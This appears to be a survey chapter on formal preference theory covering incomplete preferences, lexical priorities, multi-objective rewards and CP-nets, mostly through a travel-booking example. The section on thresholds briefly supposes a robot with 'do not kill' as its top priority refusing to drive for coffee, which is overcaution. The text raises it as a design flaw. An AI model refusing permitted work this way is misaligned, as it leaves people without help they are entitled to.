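Beliefs can also be imprecise. If the booking agent can only place the probability that the airline will drop its fee between 0.8 and 0.95, it has a gap between paying now and waiting, because paying is better at 0.8 and waiting is better at 0.95. This is so even if the agent ranks F, F-minus and T completely. Nau distinguishes sets of probabilities, sets of utilities and sets of paired probabilities and utilities, and notes that statisticians already use sets of probabilities widely.

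### Differences too small to notice

Nau doubts completeness partly because people have limited powers of discrimination. The psychologist Duncan Luce built a model of preference on this idea in 1956. In his model, called a semiorder, each option has a number, and the agent strictly prefers A to B only if A's number is higher by more than a fixed threshold.

Suppose a traveller overlooks fare differences of 5 euros or less, and the same flight is on sale at 80, 84 and 88 euros. She has no preference between the first and second fares or between the second and third, but she prefers the first to the third. Luce counted the unnoticed differences as indifference, which is then not transitive. One can also leave those pairs of fares unranked, which makes the preference relation transitive but incomplete.

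These three flights pass the small-improvement test, because the 80-euro flight is an improvement on the 88-euro one, yet she ranks neither against the flight at 84. So the test alone can't show whether two options are hard to compare or merely hard to tell apart, but a test with two improvements can. Suppose F-plus and T-plus are the flight and the train with a 10-euro bonus. In a semiorder, an agent that prefers F-plus to F and T-plus to T must also prefer F-plus to T or T-plus to F. This is because the steps from F to F-plus and from T to T-plus each exceed the threshold, so their sum exceeds twice the threshold. The steps from T to F-plus and from F to T-plus have the same sum, so at least one of them must exceed the threshold too.

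The booking agent's preferences break this rule. The ranking of F-plus and T reverses at w = 0.625, and the ranking of T-plus and F reverses at w = 0.5, so both pairs are gaps. Therefore, no threshold of any size can reproduce the agent's preferences.

### Two sealed envelopes

These four options create a problem when chance is involved. In a travel version of Hare's problem, someone tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes gets the flight ticket and which gets the train ticket, seals both, and then clips a 10-euro note to the right-hand one. The traveller may take either envelope.

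| Envelope | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | F | T |
| Right | T-plus | F-plus |

Both envelopes offer an even chance of each ticket, and the right-hand one adds 10 euros, so it seems obvious that the traveller should take it. But if the coin landed heads, the choice is between F and T-plus, and if it landed tails, between T and F-plus. The traveller has no preference in either case, and so knows in advance that the right-hand envelope contains nothing preferable to what is in the left.

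Francis and Gustafsson present this as a conflict between two principles. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome X, the first gives at least as high a chance as the second of an outcome at least as good as X, and for some X it gives a higher chance. Under this principle the traveller must take the right-hand envelope. Statewise Maximality permits an agent not to prefer one gamble to another if there is no state of the world in which the first has a preferable outcome, so the traveller may take the left-hand envelope.

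The set-of-utilities rule agrees with Stochastic Dominance. The left envelope has an expected cost of 165 + 100w and the right one 155 + 100w, 10 euros less at every w. Hare leans towards a rule he calls prospectism, which gives the same verdict. It permits an action if the agent's missing rankings can be filled in, consistently with its existing ones, so that the action has the highest expected utility.

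Bales and colleagues argue that you may take the left envelope. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits any action whose outcome is no worse than the alternatives in every state. They reject Hare's argument that the money is a reason to go right and nothing is a reason to go left. Suppose a charity flips a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets one for a casual-clothes shop, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box, and the charity also adds a suit to each box. If you want a suit together with the casual voucher far more than anything else, you should take the left box, even though the boxes offer equal chances of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right one has the dollar.

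The item-by-item method fails in this example because the suit is worth much more with one of the vouchers. A 10-euro note is worth the same with either ticket, so the example doesn't show that the method fails for the envelopes.

They also object that prospectism is too delicate. If a die decides the contents, so that the right-hand envelope holds the train ticket with probability five sixths, the rule again permits either envelope. This is true, but with a limited range of w the rule is less delicate than the example suggests. The traveller must still take the right-hand envelope whenever the chance that it holds the train ticket is between about 43 and 59 per cent.

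Assuming that gaps are permissible, Francis and Gustafsson attack the case for the left envelope. One argument for it is that a traveller who could see inside would have no preference, and that one may defer to a better-informed version of oneself. But if one bet pays 10 euros on heads and another pays 10 euros on tails, anyone who sees how the coin lands will prefer one of them, even though one should be indifferent before the toss. Deference therefore needs limits, and Francis and Gustafsson find no principled limit that allows deference about having no preference but rules it out in cases like this one.

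The other argument is that only final outcomes matter, so a state in which the agent prefers neither outcome should not count for or against either gamble. If so, an agent should prefer a gamble that is better than another in at least one state and worse in none. Three gambles over equally likely states illustrate the consequences.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | F | T | F-minus |
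| Second | F-minus | F | T |
| Third | T | F-minus | F |

The first gamble is better than the second in state 1, the second is better than the third in state 2, and the third is better than the first in state 3. In the other states, each of these pairs is unranked. The result is a cycle of strict preferences among gambles that offer identical chances. A stronger version of Competitiveness, which Bales and colleagues also find attractive, leads to the same cycle in pairwise choices. The weaker version they rely on does not.

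To refute the weaker version, Francis and Gustafsson argue that the traveller shouldn't care which side of the coin goes with which ticket. They begin with a coach trip that is worse than both F and T in price, duration and emissions. Surely it doesn't matter whether heads brings the flight and tails the coach or the reverse, and the same goes for the train and the coach. They then consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

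| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | F | T | coach |
| Second | coach | T | F |
| Third | T | coach | F |
| Fourth | T | F | coach |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by a swap between the coach and one of the tickets, so the traveller is indifferent between the two. This step uses Savage's sure-thing principle, which lets an agent ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. By transitivity, the traveller is indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth. These have the same outcome in state 3, and F and T are swapped in the other states. So the traveller is also indifferent between the left envelope and a reversed one with T on heads and F on tails. The right envelope beats the reversed one by 10 euros in both states, so the traveller must prefer it to the left one.

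A critic can say that the indifference about the coach assumes the conclusion. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the indifference concerns only outcomes the agent can compare in every respect, and that denying it would mean giving up reasoning from chances almost entirely. That seems a lot to give up to keep it permissible to take the left envelope.

### A gamble whose prizes are no better

Lederman would take the right-hand envelope too, but he thinks a harder conflict remains. His example is Mira, who has five marbles and five matchsticks and likes them in very different ways. Each extra marble is worth as much to her as the last, and the same is true of matchsticks. She is also risk-neutral. She has no preference about whether to trade two marbles for four matchsticks, or about whether to trade two matchsticks for four marbles.

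Mira's case also gives us another argument against Statewise Maximality. Suppose one bet loses her four matchsticks on heads and wins her four matchsticks on tails, while another loses her two marbles on heads and wins her four marbles on tails. The first is worth nothing on average and the second is worth one marble, so she should take the second. But she plausibly doesn't prefer the second bet's result on either heads or tails, so Statewise Maximality would let her take the first.

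The harder case is a coin toss between the two trades that she can't rank against what she has. On average it brings her one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift. On the other hand, she will end up with one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to staying put. Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance captures this second thought: an agent that prefers one gamble to another must prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second. (The sealed envelopes don't test the principle, because F-plus is preferable to F, though the two occur on different sides of the coin.)

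The independence axiom leads to the opposite answer, in three steps.

1. An even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks is exactly as good to Mira as no bet, and so is the same bet in marbles. By independence, so is a four-sided die with one face for each of these four results.
2. Improve two faces. When she loses four matchsticks, she also gets four marbles, and when she loses four marbles, she also gets four matchsticks. She prefers this die to no bet.
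3. Two faces now bring four marbles, with a loss of four matchsticks on one and no change on the other. Together they are as good as four marbles for two matchsticks. The remaining two faces are likewise as good as four matchsticks for two marbles. So the improved die is as good as the coin toss between the trades, and she must prefer that toss to no bet.

Any agent represented by a set of utility functions obeys independence, so the same result applies to it. Suppose a hire car costs 110 euros, takes 6.5 hours and emits 100 kg, which is the average of F and T plus 10 euros. Its full cost is 175 + 100w. The order of the full costs reverses at w = 0.6875 for the car and F, and at w = 0.4375 for the car and T, so the agent doesn't rank the car against either. A coin toss between F and T has an expected cost of 165 + 100w, which is 10 euros less at every w, so the agent prefers the toss to the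 car.

Francis and Gustafsson accept such preferences. They imagine a choice between a job package of 160,000 dollars with 35 days of holiday and a gamble with an even chance of 100,000 dollars with 55 days or 200,000 dollars with 5 days. The fixed package offers more pay and more holiday than the gamble does on average, so someone who values both evenly could reasonably prefer it to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's packages. On their view, an agent should care about the pay and the holiday, and has no further reason to care whether one whole package ranks above another.

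Lederman is less comfortable, because Mira would have to value something about the gamble as a whole that none of its prizes has. He thinks her preference could be partly explained if one trade really is better for her than keeping what she has and it is only indeterminate which. The hire car example fits this explanation well. At every w from 0.2 to 1, at least one of F and T is better than the car, so an agent that is merely undecided about w has a good reason to prefer the toss. If price and emissions are incommensurable, there is no correct w to be undecided about, so this explanation does not apply.

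He therefore develops a rival theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence. In this theory, an agent who can rank all of a gamble's prizes against one another must value the gamble at its average. Mira should accept a toss that wins her four of each item or loses her two of each, but she need not accept the toss between the two trades, although the averages are the same. Lederman proves that the theory is consistent with Stochastic Dominance, so under it an agent should still choose the right-hand envelope. He doubts that the theory is correct, and he also considers what he calls the "nuclear option" of denying that incomplete preferences can be rational. That would end the conflict, because for an agent with a complete ordering, Negative Dominance requires only that one gamble be at least as good as another when each of its prizes is at least as good as every prize of the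 other.

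## Weighted criteria and strict priorities

The traveller can rank F and T once they settle on a single value of w, the cost in euros of a kilogram of CO2. At w = 0.2 the traveller books the flight (156 euros against 214), and at w = 1 the train (230 against 300). Two travellers with these weights can agree on every fact about the trips and on the value of an hour, and still want different tickets because they disagree about w.

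A ranking can also leave out how strong a preference is. At w = 0.4, the full costs of F, F-minus and T are 192, 202 and 218 euros, which gives the same ranking as w = 0.2. But if the railway cuts its fare by 30 euros, the traveller with w = 0.4 switches to the train (188 euros against 192), while the traveller with w = 0.2 still prefers the flight by 28 euros.

An ordering can still contain such information if it ranks every combination of price, duration and emissions. It would then include the discounted train, and so would show who switches and at what fare. Even this larger ordering does not show why someone trades time for emissions at a given rate, or whether they have settled on a rate at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that a single utility function can neglect values that have no common measure. They would restrict learned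 reward functions to narrow tasks and to contexts where people are willing to weigh their values against one another.

### Adding up the criteria

The full-cost formula is an example of additive multi-attribute utility. Its general form is

U(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x),

where vᵢ(x) is option x's score on criterion i and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. In the travel case the scores are the price, the hours and the kilograms of CO2, each with a minus sign, and the weights are 1, 10 and w.

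The weights set an exchange rate between time and emissions. At w = 0.2 an hour is worth 50 kg of CO2, and at w = 1 it is worth 10 kg. A weight on its own doesn't measure importance, because its size depends on the units. If the agent counts emissions in grams, 0.2 becomes 0.0002 and every choice stays the same.

Cailloux and Destercke describe a matching procedure for finding an exchange rate. The interviewer shows the traveller all the details of F and all those of T except its price, then asks what train fare would make the two equally good. An answer of 62 euros implies w = 0.2, and an answer of 190 euros implies w = 1.

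Adding scores across criteria requires preferential independence. If two options are equal on some criterion, changing that shared value must not change how they compare. Cailloux and Destercke give the example of someone who prefers the scores (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). Under independence she must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but her first preference doesn't determine how she compares (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2).

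Every additive utility satisfies this condition, because equal terms cancel. The converse, that every ordering satisfying the condition has an additive utility, holds only in some cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses one of them, in which the ordering is complete, one criterion is yes-or-no, and the other has finitely many values. When both criteria have more than two values, independence doesn't guarantee an additive utility. Any rule on which cheaper and faster are always better satisfies independence, but some of these rules have no additive form.

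Independence fails when things are valuable only together. Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang, in *Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling*, use a utility function that gives 1 to a pair of items and 0 to either item alone or to neither. The items could be a train ticket to a port and a ferry ticket. A traveller wants the train ticket if she has the ferry ticket, and is otherwise indifferent to it. In an additive model, the value of both tickets plus the value of neither would equal the sum of the values of each alone, but here the first total is 1 and the second is 0. Her ordering is still complete, with both tickets first and the other three possibilities tied.

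### Weighted goals

Weighted goals can handle such combinations. A goal is a logical formula with a number attached, and the utility of an option is the sum of the numbers for the formulas it satisfies. In an example from *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009), making p and q both true is worth 4 and making r false is worth 7. The ferry case needs only one goal, "train ticket and ferry ticket", with weight 1.

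Goals can also express diminishing returns. Suppose a traveller likes wifi, a meal and a power socket, but two of them are enough. She can give a weight of 2 to having at least one, 1 to having each pair, and −2 to having all three. One amenity scores 2, two score 2 + 1 = 3, and three score 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, so the third adds nothing.

This notation is meant to save space. Twenty yes-or-no features produce 1,048,576 possible options, far too many to rank one by one. Which utility functions the notation can express depends on the formulas it allows. If each goal concerns a single feature, it can express only additive utility functions. If goals can join any number of features with "and", and weights can be negative, it can express every utility function, each with exactly one set of weights. The weight of a combination is the utility of having just those features minus the weights of all the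 smaller combinations it contains, including the empty one. In the worst case, this requires as many weights as there are options, so it saves no space.

Checking one option against a list of goals is easy, but finding the best option may be hard. Uckelman and colleagues show that the search problem ranges from solvable in linear time to NP-complete (a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method), depending on which formulas and weights are allowed.

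Negative weights on unwanted combinations pose no problem in principle, because they can be converted into positive weights. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2014), a paper on automated planning, replaces a penalty of 10 for making p and q both true with a reward of 10 for avoiding that combination. Every total rises by 10, so the order stays the same.

### Rewards with several components

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step is a vector with one component for each objective. *Scalar reward is not enough* gives two main reasons against reducing this vector to a weighted sum in advance.

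First, a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. For example, the hire car matches the average of F and T on every criterion, except that it costs 10 euros more than their average price. It is faster and cheaper than T and cleaner than F, so neither beats it on every criterion. But its weighted total is always worse than the average of the totals for F and T, and so worse than at least one of them, whatever positive weights the agent uses. A traveller who dislikes both very long trips and very dirty ones could still sensibly choose the car.

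This is a limit of weighted sums, and a single utility function can avoid it by penalising extremes. In reinforcement learning, though, penalising very long trips usually requires a state that records the hours travelled so far.

The second reason is that goals change. An agent that has learned how its actions affect price, duration and emissions separately can adapt at once when w rises from 0.2 to 1, while one that has seen only total costs can't tell how much of the 156 euros came from CO2.

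*Scalar reward is not enough* also argues from biology that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because an animal has to respond to pain immediately, while hunger can wait for hours or days. This argument is less convincing, since a utility function can make relief from pain more or less urgent than food depending on the animal's condition.

Recent work on language models uses the same structure. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), each user has a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The aim is to maximise the expected weighted sum of several rewards, minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. Training a separate model for every user would be expensive, so the paper proposes a small portfolio of models to serve many sets of weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studies a single model that receives the weights as an input. In *MATO* (2026),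 the objectives are also specified at the time of use, as instructions such as "use concise language", each with its own weight.

Once someone supplies the weights, these methods can use a complete ordering. Without weights or some other rule, one option ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every component of the vector and better on at least one. All other pairs with different scores are gaps in the ordering. Gaps can also occur when the agent knows only a range for w.

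### Lexical priority

A firm might refuse to accept higher emissions in exchange for any saving in money or time. It could tell its agent to minimise CO2 and to consider price and time only when options tie on emissions. This is called lexical priority, because a dictionary orders words by their second letters only when their first letters match. The agent lists each option's scores in order of priority and compares two options by the first score on which they differ.

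A weighted sum differs from lexical priority even when the weight is very large. At w = 1,000,000, a gram of CO2 is worth 1,000 euros, so the agent turns down a trip that emits one gram less but costs 1,001 euros more. Under lexical priority, it has to take that trip. A higher weight only raises the price difference at which the two rules start to choose differently.

A finite weight can reproduce the lexical order if the options are coarse and limited enough. Suppose emissions come in whole kilograms and no two trips differ by more than 1,000 euros on the other criteria. Then w = 1,001 gives the lexical order. But Benavoli and colleagues point out that a fixed bonus for obeying a rule can fail when an agent performs many tasks. If the bonus is 1,000 euros for a whole batch of trips and breaking the rule saves 300 euros a trip, the agent obeys for a batch of three and disobeys for a batch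 of four. An infinite bonus would not help, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 5, so the agent could no longer compare different ways of obeying.

Lexical priority therefore requires what theorists call non-Archimedean utility. On an Archimedean scale, enough small gains always add up to more than any given large one. With emissions first, no number of euros adds up to a gram of CO2. (Benavoli and colleagues want this kind of priority for instructions to shut down.)

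When the scales are continuous, no utility function reproduces the lexical order. At each level of emissions, there could be two trips of equal duration, one costing 100 euros and the other 200. A utility function would have to give these two trips different numbers, with an interval between them. The intervals for different levels of emissions could not overlap, because every cleaner trip ranks above every dirtier one. Each interval contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of emissions. This is impossible because one can number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not all the points on a continuous scale.

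Lexical priority also violates the continuity axiom. With emissions ranked first, the agent prefers the train at 120 euros to the train at 130, and prefers both to the flight. Continuity requires some lottery between the 120-euro train and the flight to be exactly as good as the 130-euro train. No such lottery exists, because any chance of the flight raises expected emissions above 20 kg and makes the lottery worse, while a lottery with no chance of the flight is just the 120-euro train, which is better.

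According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexical utility. Hausner and Thrall developed it in 1954. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* builds on Hausner's theorem that, for a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if it ranks lotteries by comparing lists of expected utilities in order, using later entries only to break ties.

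*Beyond Scalar Rewards* then describes a case in which two utilities suffice. One outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it, and preferences among the other outcomes satisfy all four axioms. The agent first minimises the probability of the bad outcome, and compares the expected utility of the other outcomes only when two lotteries give the bad outcome the same probability.

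Since independence still holds, the agent never has to randomise. In a finite environment with suitable discounting, it has a fixed best action in every state, wherever it starts. The firm that caps its average emissions at 100 kg may have to randomise, because its best policy is the coin toss when only F and T are available.

### Thresholds

The obvious drawback of lexical priority is that the firm's agent would pay a million euros to save a gram of CO2. If it measures emissions finely, two trips will hardly ever tie, so price will hardly ever matter. Risk makes the problem worse. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with "do not kill" as its first priority might refuse to drive out for coffee, because every drive carries some chance of a fatal accident. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that strict priorities suit only objectives that can't be traded off, and that such cases may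 be less common in practice.

Strict priorities are also difficult to use with learned estimates. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first minimises the expected number of norm violations and considers its ordinary reward last. Learned estimates for different actions are rarely exactly equal, so a tiny error in the predicted number of violations could override any amount of reward.

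The natural fix is to ignore small differences. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) describes a rule that does this, the lexicographic semiorder. The agent ranks the criteria and decides by the first one on which the options differ by more than a set threshold. If no difference is large enough, it chooses at random. But this rule can create a cycle of preferences. Suppose the agent puts emissions first with a threshold of 10 kg, then price with no threshold, and is choosing among three trips of equal duration.

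| Trip | CO2 | Price |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 kg | 100 euros |
| Y | 108 kg | 80 euros |
| Z | 116 kg | 60 euros |

X and Y differ by only 8 kg, so the agent prefers Y, which is cheaper. For the same reason it prefers Z to Y. But X and Z differ by 16 kg, so it prefers X to Z. Each trip loses to another, the menu of all three has no maximal option, and a trader can run a money pump. (The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for cycles of this kind in human choices.)

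Luce's threshold, which applies to a single scale, can't produce a strict cycle. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, identifies multiple criteria and imperfect discrimination as conditions that produce intransitivity. He argues that intransitive preferences aren't irrational, because comparisons of pairs don't determine how to choose from three options. He proposes ranking each option by its average advantage over the whole menu. This gives the agent a way to choose, but the order of two options can then depend on a third.

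A rule with slack has the same drawback. The agent could consider only trips with emissions within 10 kg of the cleanest one available, and take the cheapest of those. It would choose Y from all three trips but Z when only Y and Z are available. These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, so no complete ordering reproduces the rule.

Fixed bands avoid the cycle. If the agent treats all emissions from 100 kg up to but not including 110 kg as equal, and does the same for each later 10 kg band, then X and Y tie on emissions, Z falls into a worse band, and the ranking is Y, X, Z. Awkwardly, the agent then ignores the difference between 100 kg and 109 kg but would accept any loss on lower-priority criteria to get from 110 kg to 109 kg.

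Designers can also set minimum levels for some objectives. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that helpfulness and harmlessness in a language model have no natural common scale. Its method maximises a primary objective while keeping the others above adjustable minimum levels. A minimum level doesn't determine how to rank two options that both fall below it, so a complete ordering needs another rule for those.

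Some scoring formulas combine priorities and thresholds without preserving the priorities. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a system to produce scientific ideas using a nine-item checklist with five primary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward counts only those. Otherwise, it counts all nine. This gives a complete ordering, but an idea that meets fewer primary items can rank higher. With one point for each item met, an idea that meets all five primary items scores 5, while one that meets three of them and all four secondary items scores 7. The early credit for secondary items is meant to give the system more feedback at the start of training.

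A veto is a threshold that produces gaps. In a simplified method from Cailloux and Destercke, one option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria and is not far worse on the third. Under majority comparison, the booking agent's preferences formed a cycle, with the flight beating the train, the train beating the bus, and the bus beating the flight. If a veto applies to any option that emits at least 100 kg more than the one it is compared with, the flight no longer beats the train. The train doesn't beat the flight either, because it is still worse on price and speed, so the two form a gap. The cycle disappears, and the train is the only maximal option. But transitivity still fails, because the agent prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the flight, but not the train to the flight.

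### When the result is a complete ordering

A rule always gives a complete ordering if it scores each option separately and then compares the scores, as single numbers or as lists compared entry by entry, starting with the first. Rules based on the differences between two options, or on the number of criteria on which one wins, are not guaranteed to give an ordering, though they may do so on a particular menu.

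| Rule | Always complete? | Always transitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | yes | yes |
| Weighted goals | yes | yes |
| Better or equal on every component | no | yes |
| Lexical priority | yes | yes |
| Lexical priority with fixed bands | yes | yes |
| Priority with a threshold on differences | yes | no |
| Majority of criteria with a veto | no | no |

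## Conditional preferences

When trips are ranked by a weighted sum of price, time and emissions, a lower price always counts in a trip's favour. But many preferences people state hold only under a condition. A traveller may want to fly on weekdays, when she has little time, but take the train at weekends. In *We'll give you what you want*, Abdel-Keream, Bessler and colleagues (2023) say service robots should be able to represent such preferences, like that of a person who likes to cook, except on days when they work, when they want their spouse to do it.

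On one view, conditional preferences are the ones an agent actually has, and any ranking of complete outcomes has to be derived from them. This is most plausible when outcomes have many features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible outcomes and 523,776 pairs, and no traveller has thought about more than a few of these. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) start from the same difficulty, that most users of decision software lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to supply a full preference relation or a utility function, though they can state a few conditional preferences.

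### All else being equal

Sören Halldén began the philosophical study of such statements in 1957, and Georg Henrik von Wright developed a logic of preference in 1963. Boutilier and colleagues give an example from a later contributor, Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better for their living room than a square one. He meant that it would be better than a square table of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one. This is a ceteris paribus preference, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Abdel-Keream and colleagues point out that without this qualification, someone who prefers coffee to tea would also have to prefer drinking coffee in agony to drinking tea while feeling splendid.

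Let x and x′ be two values of a feature, z a condition, and y any combination of values for the remaining features. An agent prefers x to x′ given z, ceteris paribus, if

xyz ≻ x′yz for every y.

"On weekdays, flight over train" ranks a weekday flight above a weekday train when both have window seats or both have aisle seats. It doesn't rank a weekday flight with an aisle seat against a weekday train with a window seat, because these differ in both transport and seat.

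### Building a CP-net

A CP-net, or conditional preference network, organises these statements in a graph. For each feature, an interviewer asks which other features affect the client's preference among its values. These are its parents, and an arrow runs from each parent to the feature. The interviewer then asks the client to rank the feature's values under every combination of its parents' values, and records the answers in a table. For the traveller, the only arrow runs from day to mode.

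| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Day | none | weekday over weekend |
| Mode | weekday | flight over train |
| Mode | weekend | train over flight |
| Seat | none | window over aisle |

Four statements cover eight outcomes here, and the saving grows with the number of features. If ten yes-or-no features form a chain, in which each one after the first depends only on the one before it, 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 statements cover 1,024 outcomes. But a feature that depends on all nine others needs 512 statements, so the method saves effort only when most features have few parents.

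To compare outcomes, one changes a single feature at a time. An improving flip replaces one value with another that the client prefers, given the current values of the parents, and leaves everything else alone. If a chain of improving flips leads from outcome B to outcome A, the client prefers A to B. With the seat held fixed, the traveller's statements give three such steps:

1. On a weekday she prefers flying, so a weekday flight beats a weekday train.
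2. She prefers weekdays, so a weekday train beats a weekend train.
3. At the weekend she prefers the train, so a weekend train beats a weekend flight.

By transitivity, the order is weekday flight, weekday train, weekend train, weekend flight. It is surprising that the weekday train ranks above the weekend train, because the first goes against the traveller's preference about the mode, the second goes against her preference about the day, and she never said which matters more to her. Boutilier and colleagues show that, in general, going against the preference about a parent feature is worse than going against the preference about a feature that depends on it.

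She might not accept this ranking. When she said she preferred weekdays, she may have been comparing the best trip on each kind of day (the weekday flight and the weekend train) without thinking about weekday trains. Brewka's *Logic Programming with Ordered Disjunction* describes work by Jérôme Lang and others that reads conditional desires in roughly this way, where a desire for *a* given *b* means only that the best outcomes with *b* also have *a*. Ordinary speech doesn't distinguish the two readings, so an interviewer building a CP-net should check whether the client would still prefer a weekday if she had to take the train.

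Once the seat varies too, the statements leave some pairs of trips unranked, such as the weekday train with a window seat and the weekday flight with an aisle seat. No chain of improving flips leads from the train to the flight, because it would have to swap a window for an aisle, which is never an improvement. No chain leads from the flight to the train either, because a weekday flight is already the best combination of day and mode. The only improving flip is from aisle to window, and none is possible after that. Of the 28 pairs of trips, the statements rank 22 and leave 6 unranked.

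Two complete orderings confirm this. One traveller might care most about the seat and rank all four window trips above all four aisle trips. Another might care about the seat only when the day and mode are the same. Both orderings fit all four statements but rank the two weekday trips in opposite ways.

Boutilier and colleagues define what follows from a network in terms of the complete orderings that fit its statements. One outcome is preferred to another if every such ordering ranks it higher. The methods that Cailloux and Destercke describe treat a person's answers in much the same way. On this reading, an unranked pair is a gap in the description of the client's preferences. Someone who thinks the client has only conditional preferences can use the same mathematics and treat the pair as a preferential gap in the client.

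### Finding the best outcome

Finding the best outcome is easy if the network is acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads from a feature back to itself. A program goes through the features, parents first, and gives each one its best value given the values already set. For the traveller, it picks a weekday, then a flight, then a window seat. This takes time proportional to the number of features. The same procedure works if a feature's value is fixed in advance, so a traveller who can go only at the weekend gets a train and a window seat.

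Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that displays medical records in this way. In their example, a physician's preferences about how to show six parts of a record take 13 lines in the tables, although there are 432 possible displays. The physician prefers to hide the CT scan and, when it is hidden, to show the X-ray with its regions marked and leave out the written notes. If a reader zooms in on part of the CT scan, the program keeps that choice fixed and repeats the procedure, then shows the plain X-ray and a summary of the notes.

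The procedure may fail if some combinations are unavailable. If only aisle seats are left on weekday flights, the weekday flight with an aisle seat and the weekday train with a window seat are both maximal, and the statements do not determine which to book.

### Comparing two outcomes

Comparing two given outcomes can be much harder than finding the best one, because the chain between them may have to change a feature and later change it back. Suppose the traveller prefers a cabin bag when she flies and a suitcase when she takes the train. Her statements then rank a weekday flight with a suitcase above a weekend flight with a cabin bag, by the following chain:

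1. weekend, flight, cabin bag
2. weekend, train, cabin bag
3. weekend, train, suitcase
4. weekday, train, suitcase
5. weekday, flight, suitcase

She flies on both the first and last trips, but every chain of improving flips between them includes a trip by train. A program that begins by changing the weekend to a weekday reaches a weekday flight with a cabin bag, which is her best trip. No improving flip is possible from there, so the program has to go back and try again. Boutilier and colleagues extend this pattern to longer chains of features. The shortest proof can take 9 flips with five features and 121 flips with 21 features.

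The difficulty depends on the shape of the network. The results below are for acyclic networks of yes-or-no features in which no feature has more than some fixed number of parents.

| Shape of the network | Difficulty of comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|
| Tree (at most one parent each) | time grows with the square of the number of features |
| No loops, even if one ignores the direction of the arrows | polynomial time |
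| At most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic network | at least as hard as NP-complete problems |

Several of these results come from research on automated planning. An improving flip resembles an action in a plan because it changes one feature when certain conditions hold. Deciding whether one outcome beats another therefore means deciding whether some plan leads from the second to the first. For the NP-completeness result, Boutilier and colleagues encode a logical formula as a network in which a chain of flips exists exactly when the formula can be true. They left open exactly how hard the problem is for acyclic networks in general.

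An online shop can often use a weaker comparison, because it can list products in any order that doesn't contradict the customer's statements. If those statements don't rank two products, either can come first. For an acyclic network with complete tables, finding such an order takes time proportional to the number of features multiplied by the square of the number of products.

### Loops and ties

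Preferences can also depend on each other. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, use the example of a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and also meat with red wine and fish with white. The network for her preferences has arrows in both directions between the wine and the food. Her preferences are still consistent, and two meals are maximal, but no acyclic network can express them.

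Other loops produce contradictions. Suppose a traveller would rather fly than take the train on weekdays, but would rather take the train at weekends. Airports are quieter at weekends and trains are more frequent on weekdays, so if she flies she would rather go at the weekend, and if she takes the train she would rather go on a weekday. She therefore prefers a weekday flight to a weekday train, a weekday train to a weekend train, a weekend train to a weekend flight, and a weekend flight to a weekday flight. These strict preferences form a cycle, with the usual problems, even though each one sounds reasonable.

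Goldsmith and colleagues show that for networks with loops, detecting such contradictions and comparing two outcomes are both PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Most experts think its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Tom Bylander had shown in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and their proof reverses the link with planning by translating planning problems into networks.

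These are worst cases. A program can still check quickly that no other outcome beats a given one, because it only has to try a single flip of each feature. Finding such an outcome may take a long search, and there may be none.

Boutilier and colleagues consider only acyclic networks. They argue that a loop makes all its features equally important, which is rarely what people want, and that one can often remove a loop by merging its features. The diner's wine and food would become one feature with four values. This works for two features, but merging ten yes-or-no features would bring back the list of 1,024 outcomes that the network was meant to avoid.

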